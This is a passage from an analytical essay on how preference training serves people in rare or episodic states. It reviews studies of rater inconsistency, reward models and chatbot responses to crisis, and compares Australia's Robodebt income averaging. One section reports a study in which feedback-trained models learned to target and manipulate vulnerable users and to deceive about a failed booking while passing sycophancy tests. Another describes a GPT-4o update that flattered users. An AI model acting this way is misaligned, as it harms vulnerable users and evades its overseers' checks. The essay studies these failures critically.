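Harry and colleagues acknowledge that having only three posts per person inflates the between-person share, and they call 26% a likely upper limit. When Harry and Feng (2026) later corrected for this in *Personas Are Not People*, using the five main personality traits in the same data, the share fell to about 1%. The sorting into types also looks nearly random. If the posts had fallen by chance into six equally common types, 2.8% of people would have all three posts in one type and 55.6% would have three different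 types. The actual figures were 5.3% and 50.7%.

Almost 99% of the variance is now within people, but this may not strengthen the case for states, because that share includes measurement error, and probably a lot of it. The two sets of scores barely agree on any single scale, with an average correlation of 0.06. If both methods measured the same thing with independent errors of equal size, 94% of the variance in each would be error. Harry and colleagues attribute the low correlation to differences in calibration, but a correlation doesn't change when one method's scores are all higher or more spread out than the other's.

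Agreement looks much better when Harry and colleagues compare the whole pattern of 26 scores for each post, with an average correlation of 0.71. Some of this correlation would appear even for unrelated posts, because the questionnaires use different ranges and most people score higher on kindness than on gambling. Noise would also give similar ICCs for all 26 scales and both methods, contrary to what Harry and colleagues argue. It would put every ICC near 25%, and with 1,667 people, chance would typically move each estimate by only about one percentage point.

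A comparison with Fleeson's work also points towards error. His ICCs typically ranged from 0.20 to 0.40, according to Harry and colleagues, and he used people's own reports of their behaviour. The drop to about 0.01 therefore probably comes more from error in reading personality from a single post than from how changeable people are.

The scores do contain some signal. Posts in a forum for people considering suicide scored higher on neuroticism and lower on feeling competent than posts in a general forum, and posts about personal finance scored higher on security and achievement. Both methods found all five differences that Harry and colleagues had predicted. But a forum's topic affects its vocabulary, and people choose where to post. The scores also describe how people present themselves in writing, which is different from what would help them. Someone who writes a frightened post could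 need reassurance or a phone number, or could have already dealt with the problem and want to talk about it.

### Raters who change their answers

Repeated judgements are closer to what preference training uses. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed on up to eight features, such as the years of life each would gain, how many dependants they had and how much they used to drink. The main analysis covers 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of five sessions, which ran over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features randomly reordered each time.

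On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair of patients 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. Answers were most stable for the easiest pairs, where nearly every feature favoured the same patient. Keswani and colleagues also found more changes among people who considered more features and those who took longer to decide. They infer that the changes aren't just random noise.

The link with difficulty doesn't support that inference, because random noise also changes more answers when two options are nearly equal, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Their analysis of change over time is more informative. They fitted a small model to each person's choices in each session and measured how often the models from two sessions agreed, after correcting for chance. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was only −0.12. Noise alone would make the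 models disagree just as much after two days as after ten, so some people probably did change how they decided.

To see how this affects training, Keswani and colleagues split people at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of the models fitted to them. Models trained on a person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. For a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 points. The personal models were more accurate than this pooled model for every group, but their advantage was about 11 points smaller for the unstable people. When the researchers trained personal models on a single session, the unstable group's error also rose over later comparisons in three of four tests, which again suggests real change.

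The reasons remain unclear. Many of the steadier participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues admit that choices alone can't settle this for an individual, and recommend asking people for their reasons. (If the change is real, a developer still has to decide which of a person's judgements should count.)

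Their design does allow a sharper test for episodes, which is to compare how often people contradict themselves within a session and between sessions. Suppose the woman in the planning example compares A and B twice in every session, and the sessions are far enough apart that each falls in a fresh week. If her choices are noise-free, she never contradicts herself within a session, but her judgements from two different sessions conflict $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$ of the time. A second woman, who has no episodes and picks A nine times in ten at random, contradicts herself 18% of the time both within sessions and between them. The main stability measure would not distinguish the two women, because it pools all the repeats and gives both a score of 90%.

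Retest figures are hard to interpret without such a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who judged the same pairs twice made the same choice 68% of the time. Someone with fixed preferences would do the same if she had an independent 80% chance of choosing her preferred option each time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. The result is therefore compatible with no change in anyone's needs or with considerable change.

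### Removing inconsistent raters

Developers may be tempted to treat one person's contradictory ratings as faulty data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings don't express a real preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that small changes in wording can alter their answers. In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, PluriHarms, someone gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harm rating of 100 and a reworded version a rating of 0.

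Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person had given the same exchange ratings at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 involved no real preference, 14 involved a preference made up on the spot, 4 were errors in doing the task, and 1 reflected a genuine view that hadn't yet settled. They had no explanations from the raters and relied largely on the content, reasoning that a greeting gives nobody a basis for a preference. Under this approach, someone who found a cheerful greeting irritating on a bad day would count as having no preference.

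Their scheme treats stability over time as a sign that a preference is genuine. They accept that a varying preference can reflect legitimate considerations, but they have no category for the kind that an episodic need produces, which is firm in each state but differs between states.

They found that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. But they measured inconsistency across different prompts rather than over time. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm, they divided the variance of the rater's scores on at least five prompts by the variance expected from a random set of that rater's scores. Someone who gives every self-harm prompt a high score therefore looks consistent, while someone who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones may look inconsistent without ever having changed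 her mind.

Raters who were more consistent by this measure also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Removing the others therefore makes the remaining panel stricter, which could explain many of the reversals. The result shows that the choice of raters strongly affects the label, but it isn't evidence that a fifth of labels depend on people who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. They could test only traits, so a rater's state on the day might still explain some of it.

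Filtering out raters who contradict themselves on true repeats could harm people with episodic needs. Suppose every rater is like the woman in the planning example and compares A and B in two separate weeks. If their choices are noise-free, 81% pick A both times, 1% pick B both times and 18% contradict themselves. If the developer drops that 18%, A wins 81 of every 82 remaining comparisons, and its lead doubles from 2.20 to 4.39. Only 1.2% of the remaining judgements come from episodes, too few to make B the better single answer in that data. The remaining data would look very reliable, but the filter would have removed nearly all the evidence that anyone ever needs a single step.

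### Whether chat models adapt to a described state

Harry and colleagues also tested whether language models respond to a person's state. They wrote descriptions of the six psychological types, such as a distressed and vulnerable person or a driven and assertive one. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B then answered 127 questions about opinions and everyday dilemmas, once without a description and once with each of the six. On a measure of similarity in meaning, answers given with a description differed from the plain answer by 20.6% on average, and the difference was nearly the same for every type, between 19.4% and 21.9%. Harry and colleagues conclude that the models are "state-blind" and give a panicking user essentially the same response as a confident one.

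The experiment didn't test how the model would treat a user like the person described. Its prompt told the model that it was that person and should answer authentically as them, so the experiment measured role-play. Llama's answer in the distressed role, for example, began by saying that it was unsure and worried about what might happen, which would be a poor way to reassure a distressed user. The descriptions were also lists of personality scores, values and attitudes to risk, which seem closer to lasting traits than to a temporary mood.

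The result is weaker than it sounds, even as a test of acting. Six answers can be equally far from the plain one and still differ from each other. Average similarity between the answers ranged from 0.77 for Llama to 0.85 for Qwen, where 1 means identical. Each model answered each version of a question only once, so the researchers could not measure how much two answers to the same prompt would differ. A general measure of similarity in meaning could also fail to distinguish one step from a full plan on the same subject.

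The models date from 2024, and newer ones do seem to respond. Harry and Feng used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, to simulate Black American adults rating advertisements for a clinical trial. By chance, 479 of the simulated people answered at least once in a state of distrust towards medical institutions and at least once in another state. On five-point scales, distrust lowered their ratings of the advertisement's appeal by 1.76 points and their willingness to recommend the trial by 2.44.

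Here too, the model was playing a role, and its responses were also sensitive to incidental wording. The real survey had measured how the effect of one advertisement varied with trust in healthcare. Simulated people with fixed profiles matched the direction of five of its six results, but matched none after the researchers added one neutral sentence naming the advertisement's theme. The tests by Li and colleagues are better evidence of how current models treat a user. In those tests, stating a change of preference in the prompt helped, but not reliably.

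### Simulated people who hardly change

Harry and Feng are mainly concerned with simulated populations, which researchers often use in place of real users. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a fixed profile of each Reddit user and had it answer as that person in each of the three forums. Stable differences between people accounted for 91% of the variance in the simulated personality scores, and for 80% when the prompt also named the forum. Giving each simulated person an identity that changed with the forum reduced the share to 28.5% on average, and the results varied widely across the five traits.

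The figure for the real users was about 1%, but that comparison exaggerates the gap because the real users' scores come from the noisy analysis of posts, while the simulated users' scores are the model's direct ratings. Still, a simulated person who is 91% stable is far steadier than the people in Fleeson's studies. Simulated users with fixed profiles rarely, if ever, have an episode, so developers who test personalisation on them will seldom see how it handles one.

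Harry and Feng separate two ways in which a situation can affect behaviour. Some effects are much the same for everyone, while others are particular to one person. To isolate the particular part for person $p$ in context $c$, they subtract what is typical of her and what is typical of the context:

$$R_{p,c} = Y_{p,c} - \bar Y_{p,\cdot} - \bar Y_{\cdot,c} + \bar Y_{\cdot,\cdot}.$$

Here $\bar Y_{p,\cdot}$ is her average over contexts, $\bar Y_{\cdot,c}$ is everyone's average in that context, and the last term is the overall average. In the planning example the whole expression is always zero, because an episode changes every woman's needs in the same way. An assistant then only has to recognise the episode. If one woman wants a single step in a relapse and another wants to talk through everything she has had to cancel, the assistant also has to know how a relapse changes each woman's needs.

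A fixed profile can't supply that knowledge, according to a proof in the paper. A simulation's output depends only on the profile, the context and random noise. If neither the profile nor the context contains any information about how this person differs from others of her type, the output can't be correlated with those differences, however large the model is. The result rests mostly on that assumption, which Harry and Feng accept is false when a profile includes a person's own behaviour in different situations. The proof therefore counts against profiles that list traits, but it doesn't rule out one that records what helped in her last three relapses.

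### Reward models and the user's state

The reward model matters more for training than a chat model's acting ability. Harry and colleagues had GPT-4o write one ordinary answer to each of the 127 questions. Three public reward models then scored each answer with and without a description of the user at the start of the prompt. The table gives the change in average score divided by the spread of the scores, a standard measure of effect size.

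| Description of the user | Skywork | DeBERTa | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed, vulnerable | −1.12 | −1.08 | +0.76 |
| Driven, assertive | −1.02 | −1.11 | +0.31 |
| Self-actualised | −1.09 | −0.91 | +0.77 |
| Supportive, conventional | −1.02 | −0.90 | +0.58 |
| Nonconformist, sceptical | −1.07 | −0.89 | +0.71 |
| Risk-seeking, detached | −1.12 | −1.16 | +0.61 |

Harry and colleagues emphasise the first row, where one model raised the score of an answer to a distressed user and the other two lowered it by more than a standard deviation. They warn that a chat model trained with ArmoRM would learn to prioritise vulnerable people, while one trained with Skywork would learn to neglect them.

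The other rows make this much less alarming. Each reward model's scores moved in the same direction for all six types, and Skywork's changes were almost identical across them. The models seem to have responded mainly to the presence of a long description. Only ArmoRM's score changes differed clearly between the distressed user and the driven one, and its changes for the self-actualised user were just like those for the distressed user.

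A higher score for one kind of user doesn't mean that training will favour her. Training depends only on the gaps between the scores of answers to the same prompt. If ArmoRM raises the scores of the full plan and the single step by the same amount when the user is distressed, the trained model behaves as it would have without the increase. The user's state affects training only if it changes the gap between two answers' scores, and an experiment with one answer per question can't detect that.

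Harry and colleagues judge the reward models by the rule that an answer should get the same score whatever the user's state. They compare this to grading a teacher, who shouldn't lose marks for having anxious students. But an examiner can't judge whether the teacher was right to reassure a student without knowing that the student was anxious. In the planning example, a reward model that followed the rule would have to score A above B by the same margin in an episode as in an ordinary week, even if the woman had said she was ill, which would deliberately recreate the problem of hidden context. The rule also conflicts with their wish for chat models that adapt to the user, because a model can't learn to respond to the user's state from a reward that ignores it.

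The rule makes better sense for accuracy, because a wrong drug dose is wrong whoever asks about it. For other qualities, a fairer test would score two answers to each question, one reassuring and one direct, and check whether their ranking shifts with the user's state toward the answer that real users in that state prefer.

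## Whether people in rare states fare worse with trained models

A reward model that ranked answers correctly in every state would be a good sign, but it wouldn't show what help people actually get. Direct evidence would have to come from the same users, in and out of an episode, with the same model before and after preference training. If $V$ is the average value of the model's answers to them, the relevant quantity is

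$$D = \big(V^{\text{after}}_{\text{episode}} - V^{\text{before}}_{\text{episode}}\big) - \big(V^{\text{after}}_{\text{ordinary}} - V^{\text{before}}_{\text{ordinary}}\big).$$

A negative $D$ means training did less good, or more harm, in episodes than in ordinary weeks. If the starting model in the planning example gives the full plan and the single step equally often, its value to the woman is 0.575 in an ordinary week and 0.5 in an episode. If training makes it always give the full plan, these values become 0.6 and 0, and $D$ is −0.525.

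Both comparisons are necessary. If researchers compared people who are ill with people who are well, lasting differences between the groups could explain the result. If they tested only the finished assistant, they couldn't tell whether it did worse during episodes because of its training or because crises are hard for any helper.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study of whether people in rare states fare worse with models trained on aggregated preferences. Nor does anyone seem to have followed people with bipolar disorder, chronic pain or another fluctuating condition through good and bad periods and compared the answers a chatbot gave them. The available evidence covers only parts of the question.

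### Real users who are unwell

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this question with real users. The study collected the ChatGPT histories of 766 people who had also completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about depressive symptoms over the previous two weeks. It compared the 195 people who scored at least 10, the threshold for moderate symptoms, with the other 571.

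People with more symptoms had a larger share of their conversations late at night (14.2% against 9.7%). They also sought support about twice as often (11.3% against 5.3%) in the conversations that the researchers checked for this. But ChatGPT pointed them to a professional in 16.9% of their health conversations, hardly more than the 16.0% for everyone else. It also agreed with them uncritically a little more often, though this difference did not hold up once the researchers adjusted for topic, model version and other factors. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT is generally not more sycophantic towards people with more symptoms.

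The nearly equal referral rates may reflect a gap in how ChatGPT handles severe need, as Sehgal and colleagues suggest, but the rates cover every conversation about health, and someone with depression who asks about a sore knee doesn't need more referrals than anyone else. A language model assigned the labels, and nobody validated them.

The study provides even less evidence about episodes, because each person took the questionnaire once, while many of the chat histories covered at least six months. Someone whose depression lifted a month before the survey is classified as not depressed, and so are all the conversations she had while depressed. This would tend to hide any difference in how ChatGPT treats people when they are depressed and when they are not.

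The researchers also tried to predict from a person's language whether she had moderate symptoms. Given one person with moderate symptoms and one without, their best model correctly told them apart 59% of the time. At its default setting, 34% of the people it flagged had moderate symptoms, compared with 25% of the whole sample. An assistant that tried to infer depression from a user's style would therefore be wrong about most of the people it flagged. Sehgal and colleagues suggest a gentler approach, offering help when someone discloses more than is usual for her.

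Interviews can record what people remember of their bad periods. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) reports interviews with 20 people with conditions such as depression, anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder about using language models for support. All were active users, so the sample leaves out anyone who tried a chatbot in a crisis and stopped using it.

According to the Aarhus University press release *New research*, Danish researchers searched psychiatric patients' notes for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" and found 38 patients whose illness chatbot use seemed to have worsened, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Fortune (2026) puts the number of patients screened at nearly 54,000. The 38 are 0.07% of that total, but this isn't a rate of harm, because the search could find only patients whose clinicians had mentioned a chatbot, and nobody knows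 how the 38 would have fared without one.

Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe one such patient, a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department in a manic episode brought on by drugs. His chatbot appeared to have supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The excerpts from his conversations are better evidence of what the chatbot wrote than a count of cases would be. They can't show whether preference training was responsible, or whether the chatbot would have agreed as readily with a healthy user's mistakes.

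An assistant may also help cause an episode. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who seem to drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. It adds that people can lose sleep or withdraw from others even when no single message is overtly unsafe. Even the ideal study, which would compare answers given during and outside an episode, would miss the harm done by helping to cause the episode.

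### The same answer in different circumstances

Researchers can also hold an answer fixed and change only who receives it. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, did this with questions about health and personal finance that anyone might ask. They based the questions on Reddit posts and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in the two fields then invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on debt, isolation, chronic illness and similar difficulties. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client.

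| Client | Score for a generic user | Score for this client |
|---|---|---|
| Low vulnerability | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium vulnerability, finance | 5 | about 5 |
| Medium vulnerability, health | 5 | 4 |
| High vulnerability | 5 | 3 |

On the scale, 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe. All three models showed the pattern in both fields. A developer who tested these answers without a particular user in mind would have approved advice that the same judge rated unsafe for the people most at risk.

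A judge that reads about a client's debts and isolation might mark down any answer. Kempermann and colleagues didn't validate the scores against human ratings, and they warn against relying on the exact numbers. But scores for clients with low vulnerability stayed level or rose, so the judge wasn't simply reacting to the presence of a description. The reward models that Harry and colleagues tested seem to have done that. The judge could still have been reacting to the hardship described rather than to the quality of the answer.

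Their second experiment is relevant to the defence that users can state their needs. They added one, three or five facts about the client to each question and collected new answers. In one version they chose the facts professionals considered most relevant to safety, and in another the facts ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. Neither version fully closed the gap. This may be because the models made poor use of the facts, because five facts were too few, or because the judge was biased against vulnerable clients.

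These clients differ in fairly lasting ways, so the experiment shows how an answer's safety varies between people. The same method would work for one person's changing states. For example, advice to save a fixed sum every month could be sound for someone with an irregular income after a good month but dangerous in a week without pay.

The test of user-specific safety in *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) leaves out offensive, discriminatory and privacy-violating content because a model should refuse it to everybody. It includes physical and mental health, among other categories. This division is close to Gârbacea's bounded personalisation, but it treats health as a kind of safety that can vary between users.

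Missing information explains part of the problem, however the model is trained. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) reports tests of eight models that answer questions about images. Every model scored higher on all five safety measures when it was given the user's background. Without it, the models recognised visible hazards fairly well but fell back on stock advice such as consulting a professional. Some of the improvement follows from the scoring, since a model can't fit its answer to circumstances it never saw. Still, the results suggest that much of the bad service people get in rare states would remain even with a perfect reward, if the assistant didn't know about the state.

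### How many people are in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users in the most serious states. These October 2025 estimates seem to be the latest available. The number of weekly users has since grown to more than 900 million in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and to 1.2 billion in September, according to the company.

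| Signs in a given week | Share of weekly users | Of 900 million | Of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million | 1.8 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million | 1.8 million |

The numbers of people are calculated as if the shares haven't changed. The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change significantly because detecting something this rare is hard. If 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other users would produce more false alarms than correct detections.

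A weekly share also understates how many people experience a state over a year. If all users used ChatGPT every week, and each person who showed signs of suicidal planning did so in four weeks of the year, a weekly share of 0.15% would mean that nearly 2% of users showed such signs during the year.

These states are even rarer among messages. By OpenAI's estimates, a random sample of 100,000 messages would contain about ten that suggest psychosis or mania and about fifty that suggest suicidal thoughts. A reward model trained on such a sample would have very few examples of these states to learn from, so a developer who wants good answers for people in them has to collect examples deliberately.

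In 2025, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-5 to respond better in conversations about mental health. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal answers or rating the safety of the model's answers, and OpenAI then post-trained the model further. On a set of difficult mental health conversations, the share of answers that met OpenAI's standard rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI wrote that standard, trained the model towards it and graded the results against it. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found a smaller improvement: 39% fewer undesired answers in conversations about severe mental health symptoms and 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm.

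Outside testing also found progress. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, published an evaluation of 77 model versions released by eight developers between May 2024 and July 2026. The evaluation used more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36%, and recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide.

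This is good evidence that training doesn't have to fail people in rare states. Psychosis was still rare in 2026, but the answers had improved a great deal since 2024. Rarity matters much less once a developer has named a state, collected examples of it and started measuring the results.

Transluce found that many of the remaining failures arise when a model treats a user's situation as a practical task, for instance by helping with a farewell note or with fiction that may be about the user's own suicide. Sarah Schwettmann, its chief scientist, told Axios (2026) that models aren't great at detecting distress in such requests and still help with the task. This resembles the planning example, in which the woman sends her usual request during a relapse and gets her full plan.

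Transluce's evaluation has no ordinary users for comparison, so it can't show whether people in crisis get worse help than others. Its 157 simulated users included many difficult edge cases, and automated judges scored the conversations. The evaluation also covers only states that everyone recognises as emergencies. A woman who can manage only one step this week isn't suicidal, psychotic or manic, so better responses to people in those states don't show that the answers she gets have improved.

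### Training on users' own ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest experiment on how training can harm a small group, though it doesn't involve averaging away that group's needs. The researchers trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model answered, another language model rated the answer as the user would, and the researchers trained the first model on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

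In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again. Some were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

An example with invented numbers shows why the group's small size did not protect it. Suppose the gameable 2% of users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of honest advice 30%, while other users approve of encouragement 10% of the time and of honest advice 80%.

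| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Advises everyone honestly | 79.0% |
| Encourages only gameable users | 80.2% |

A model that can't tell users apart scores highest by being honest with all of them, but a model that can gains another 1.2 points by harming the 2%. In this case, averaging over hidden context would have protected the rare group, and the model's ability to recognise these users made the harm possible. The feedback was at fault, because these users gave high ratings to answers that were bad for them.

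Williams and colleagues described the vulnerability as a trait. They told the model that wrote the users' backgrounds to imply that the users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when they didn't tell the trained model that these users were gullible. An episode could plausibly work the same way if it were visible in the conversation, since someone in a manic state may be delighted by an assistant that admires her plans. A reward that tracks her current state through her current ratings would then train the assistant to admire her plans.

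Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the trained model's harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were gameable, the model scored no differently from the original. Adding safety data to the training improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In a booking task, though, the model trained this way stopped lying about a failed booking and instead subtly tried to talk the user out of travelling.

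These results come from simulations with fairly small models and users whom the researchers designed to be exploitable. They show that training on ratings can produce targeted harm, but they don't measure how often it does.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

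The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback.

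OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive results. The result of such a trial, like any average over test cases, can hide what happens in rare states. If 0.15% of the participants were suicidal and all of them switched from approval to disapproval, overall approval would drop by only 0.15 percentage points. Some suicidal participants might well have approved of the update, since people in despair can find agreement comforting.

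The episode shows how ratings can pull a widely used model away from what helps people. It doesn't show that people in rare states suffered more than others, because the update made the model more agreeable with users in general and OpenAI published no comparison of the two groups. It's also unclear whether personalisation would have helped. OpenAI first promised more of it, but later said that stored memories had made sycophancy worse in some cases.

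### When psychiatrists disagree

If users' ratings are unreliable in a crisis, developers can ask experts instead. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested how far experts agree. Three psychiatrists each rated the same 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and the likelihood of harm. They had a detailed guide and practised together for 90 minutes beforehand.

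The psychiatrists agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation, here the share of variance that comes from real differences between answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Jafari and colleagues report that disagreement was worst on suicide and self-harm, but in their figures it was marginally higher on answers that might reinforce hallucinations. The average deviation was 0.602 points for those answers, 0.598 for suicide and 0.566 for self-harm. The lowest was 0.461, for attention-deficit disorder. The psychiatrists therefore disagreed about all the states, and somewhat more about the gravest ones.

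Interviews suggested that each psychiatrist had a coherent standard. One first considered whether an answer could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer could drive them away. The strictest emphasised cultural context, and gave a high score for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. When the most lenient psychiatrist gave an answer 4 for boundaries, the strictest gave it 2 in 96% of cases, so averaging their scores would usually produce a 3 that neither had given.

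An average can also pick an answer that nobody thinks is good. These scores are invented.

| Answer | Safety-first | Engagement-first | Culture-first | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most cautious | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.67 |
| Warmest | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.67 |
| Most open about its limits | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.67 |
| Some of each | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The last answer wins although every psychiatrist finds it mediocre. If each had rated it 4, it would have been a sensible compromise, so averaging isn't always a mistake.

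Low agreement of this kind also overstates the problem for preference training. The measure counts a difference in strictness as disagreement, but such a difference doesn't affect a reward model that learns from comparisons. If one psychiatrist gives every answer two points less than another, both still prefer the same answer in every pair. The strictest psychiatrist gave 92% of answers a 2 for boundaries, so the average ranks those answers by the other two psychiatrists' scores alone. Jafari and colleagues' scores show that an average may match no clinician's standard, but they are weaker evidence that it would rank answers in an order no clinician accepts.

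A larger panel would solve only part of the problem. By the standard formula, averaging ratings from 50 psychiatrists would raise the reliability of the boundaries score from 0.087 to about 0.83, so a second panel of 50 would give a similar average. But that average would still mix different standards. Jafari makes this point about panels of any size in Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*, which also reports that a poll of more than 100 psychiatrists split almost evenly.

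OpenAI reports that its own clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. This looks better, but the rate depends on how often clinicians approve. Two clinicians who each approved a random 85% of answers would agree about 75% of the time.

Some of the disagreement comes from unstated context. One psychiatrist said she had to imagine who was receiving each answer, and that a colleague might imagine someone else. Jafari and colleagues suggest recording each expert's approach instead of averaging across experts. A crisis line, for example, could then give more weight to the clinicians whose approach suits its callers. They concede that this doesn't work for a general assistant, because there is no way to know whether the next user is casually exploring ways to cope or is in acute crisis.

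## What averaging errors in automated benefit decisions show

Benefit systems leave much better records than chat assistants do of how they treat people in a bad period. Australia, Michigan and the United Kingdom have run benefits with rules that judged a person's need in one period by what happened over a different one. Courts and officials later reviewed many of the decisions, and sometimes worked out what a person should have received. These cases show how an accurate average can produce many wrong decisions, and how hard those decisions are to put right. They didn't involve preference training, so they can't show how pooling ratings affects people.

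### A year's income in equal fortnights

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, which became known as Robodebt, that used tax records to look for benefit recipients it might have overpaid. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, later investigated the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's findings.

Australian law requires Centrelink, the service that pays benefits, to base them on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that someone who earns little or nothing in a fortnight gets help then. But the tax office's data gave only the total that each employer had paid a recipient over a period, often the whole financial year. Robodebt's software compared this total with the income she had reported to Centrelink. If the two differed and she didn't explain why, the software divided the employer's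 total equally among the fortnights in the period and treated the result as her income in each of them. For any fortnight in which this averaged income was high enough to reduce her benefit, Centrelink claimed that it had overpaid her.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in a year, all of it in 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. In the other 13 she has no work, claims a benefit and truthfully reports zero income. Averaged over the year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so all 13 reports look false. Suppose also that a simplified benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. On an income of A$1,000 she would be entitled to only A$50, so Centrelink would demand A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all, even though she owes nothing.

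The average itself is correct. Twenty-six fortnights at A$1,000 add up to A$26,000, so a check of yearly totals would find no mistake. Part of the error comes from counting wages that she earned when she wasn't claiming. The rest comes from the shape of the benefit rule. If $b(y)$ is the benefit on an income of $y$, then

$$\frac{b(0)+b(2000)}{2} = \frac{500+0}{2} = 250, \qquad b\Big(\frac{0+2000}{2}\Big) = b(1000) = 50.$$

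Even if she had claimed all year, averaging her income before applying the rule would have cut her entitlement from A$250 a fortnight to A$50. When earnings are small, averaging can overpay the recipient. Someone who earns nothing one fortnight and A$200 the next should lose A$50 of benefit in each fortnight she works, but if her income were averaged to A$100, she would lose nothing.

### From a reason to ask to proof of a debt

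Australian officials had compared benefit and tax records for years before Robodebt. A mismatch then only prompted a compliance officer to check the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask their employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. Under Robodebt, the department that ran Centrelink sent 20,000 notices a week, and the averaged figure stood unless the recipient disproved it.

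Disproving a debt could mean finding payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people towards the website.

In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes the Commission's conclusion that, on this evidence, 60% of the planned reviews would probably produce inaccurate debts. The department went ahead, and by late January 2017 it had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the first online version.

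Some of these people had responded. They logged in and confirmed the employer's total because it was their correct income for the year. Nobody warned them that Centrelink would then work out their fortnightly income by spreading that total over fortnights in which they might not have worked.

### Deanna Amato's six fortnights

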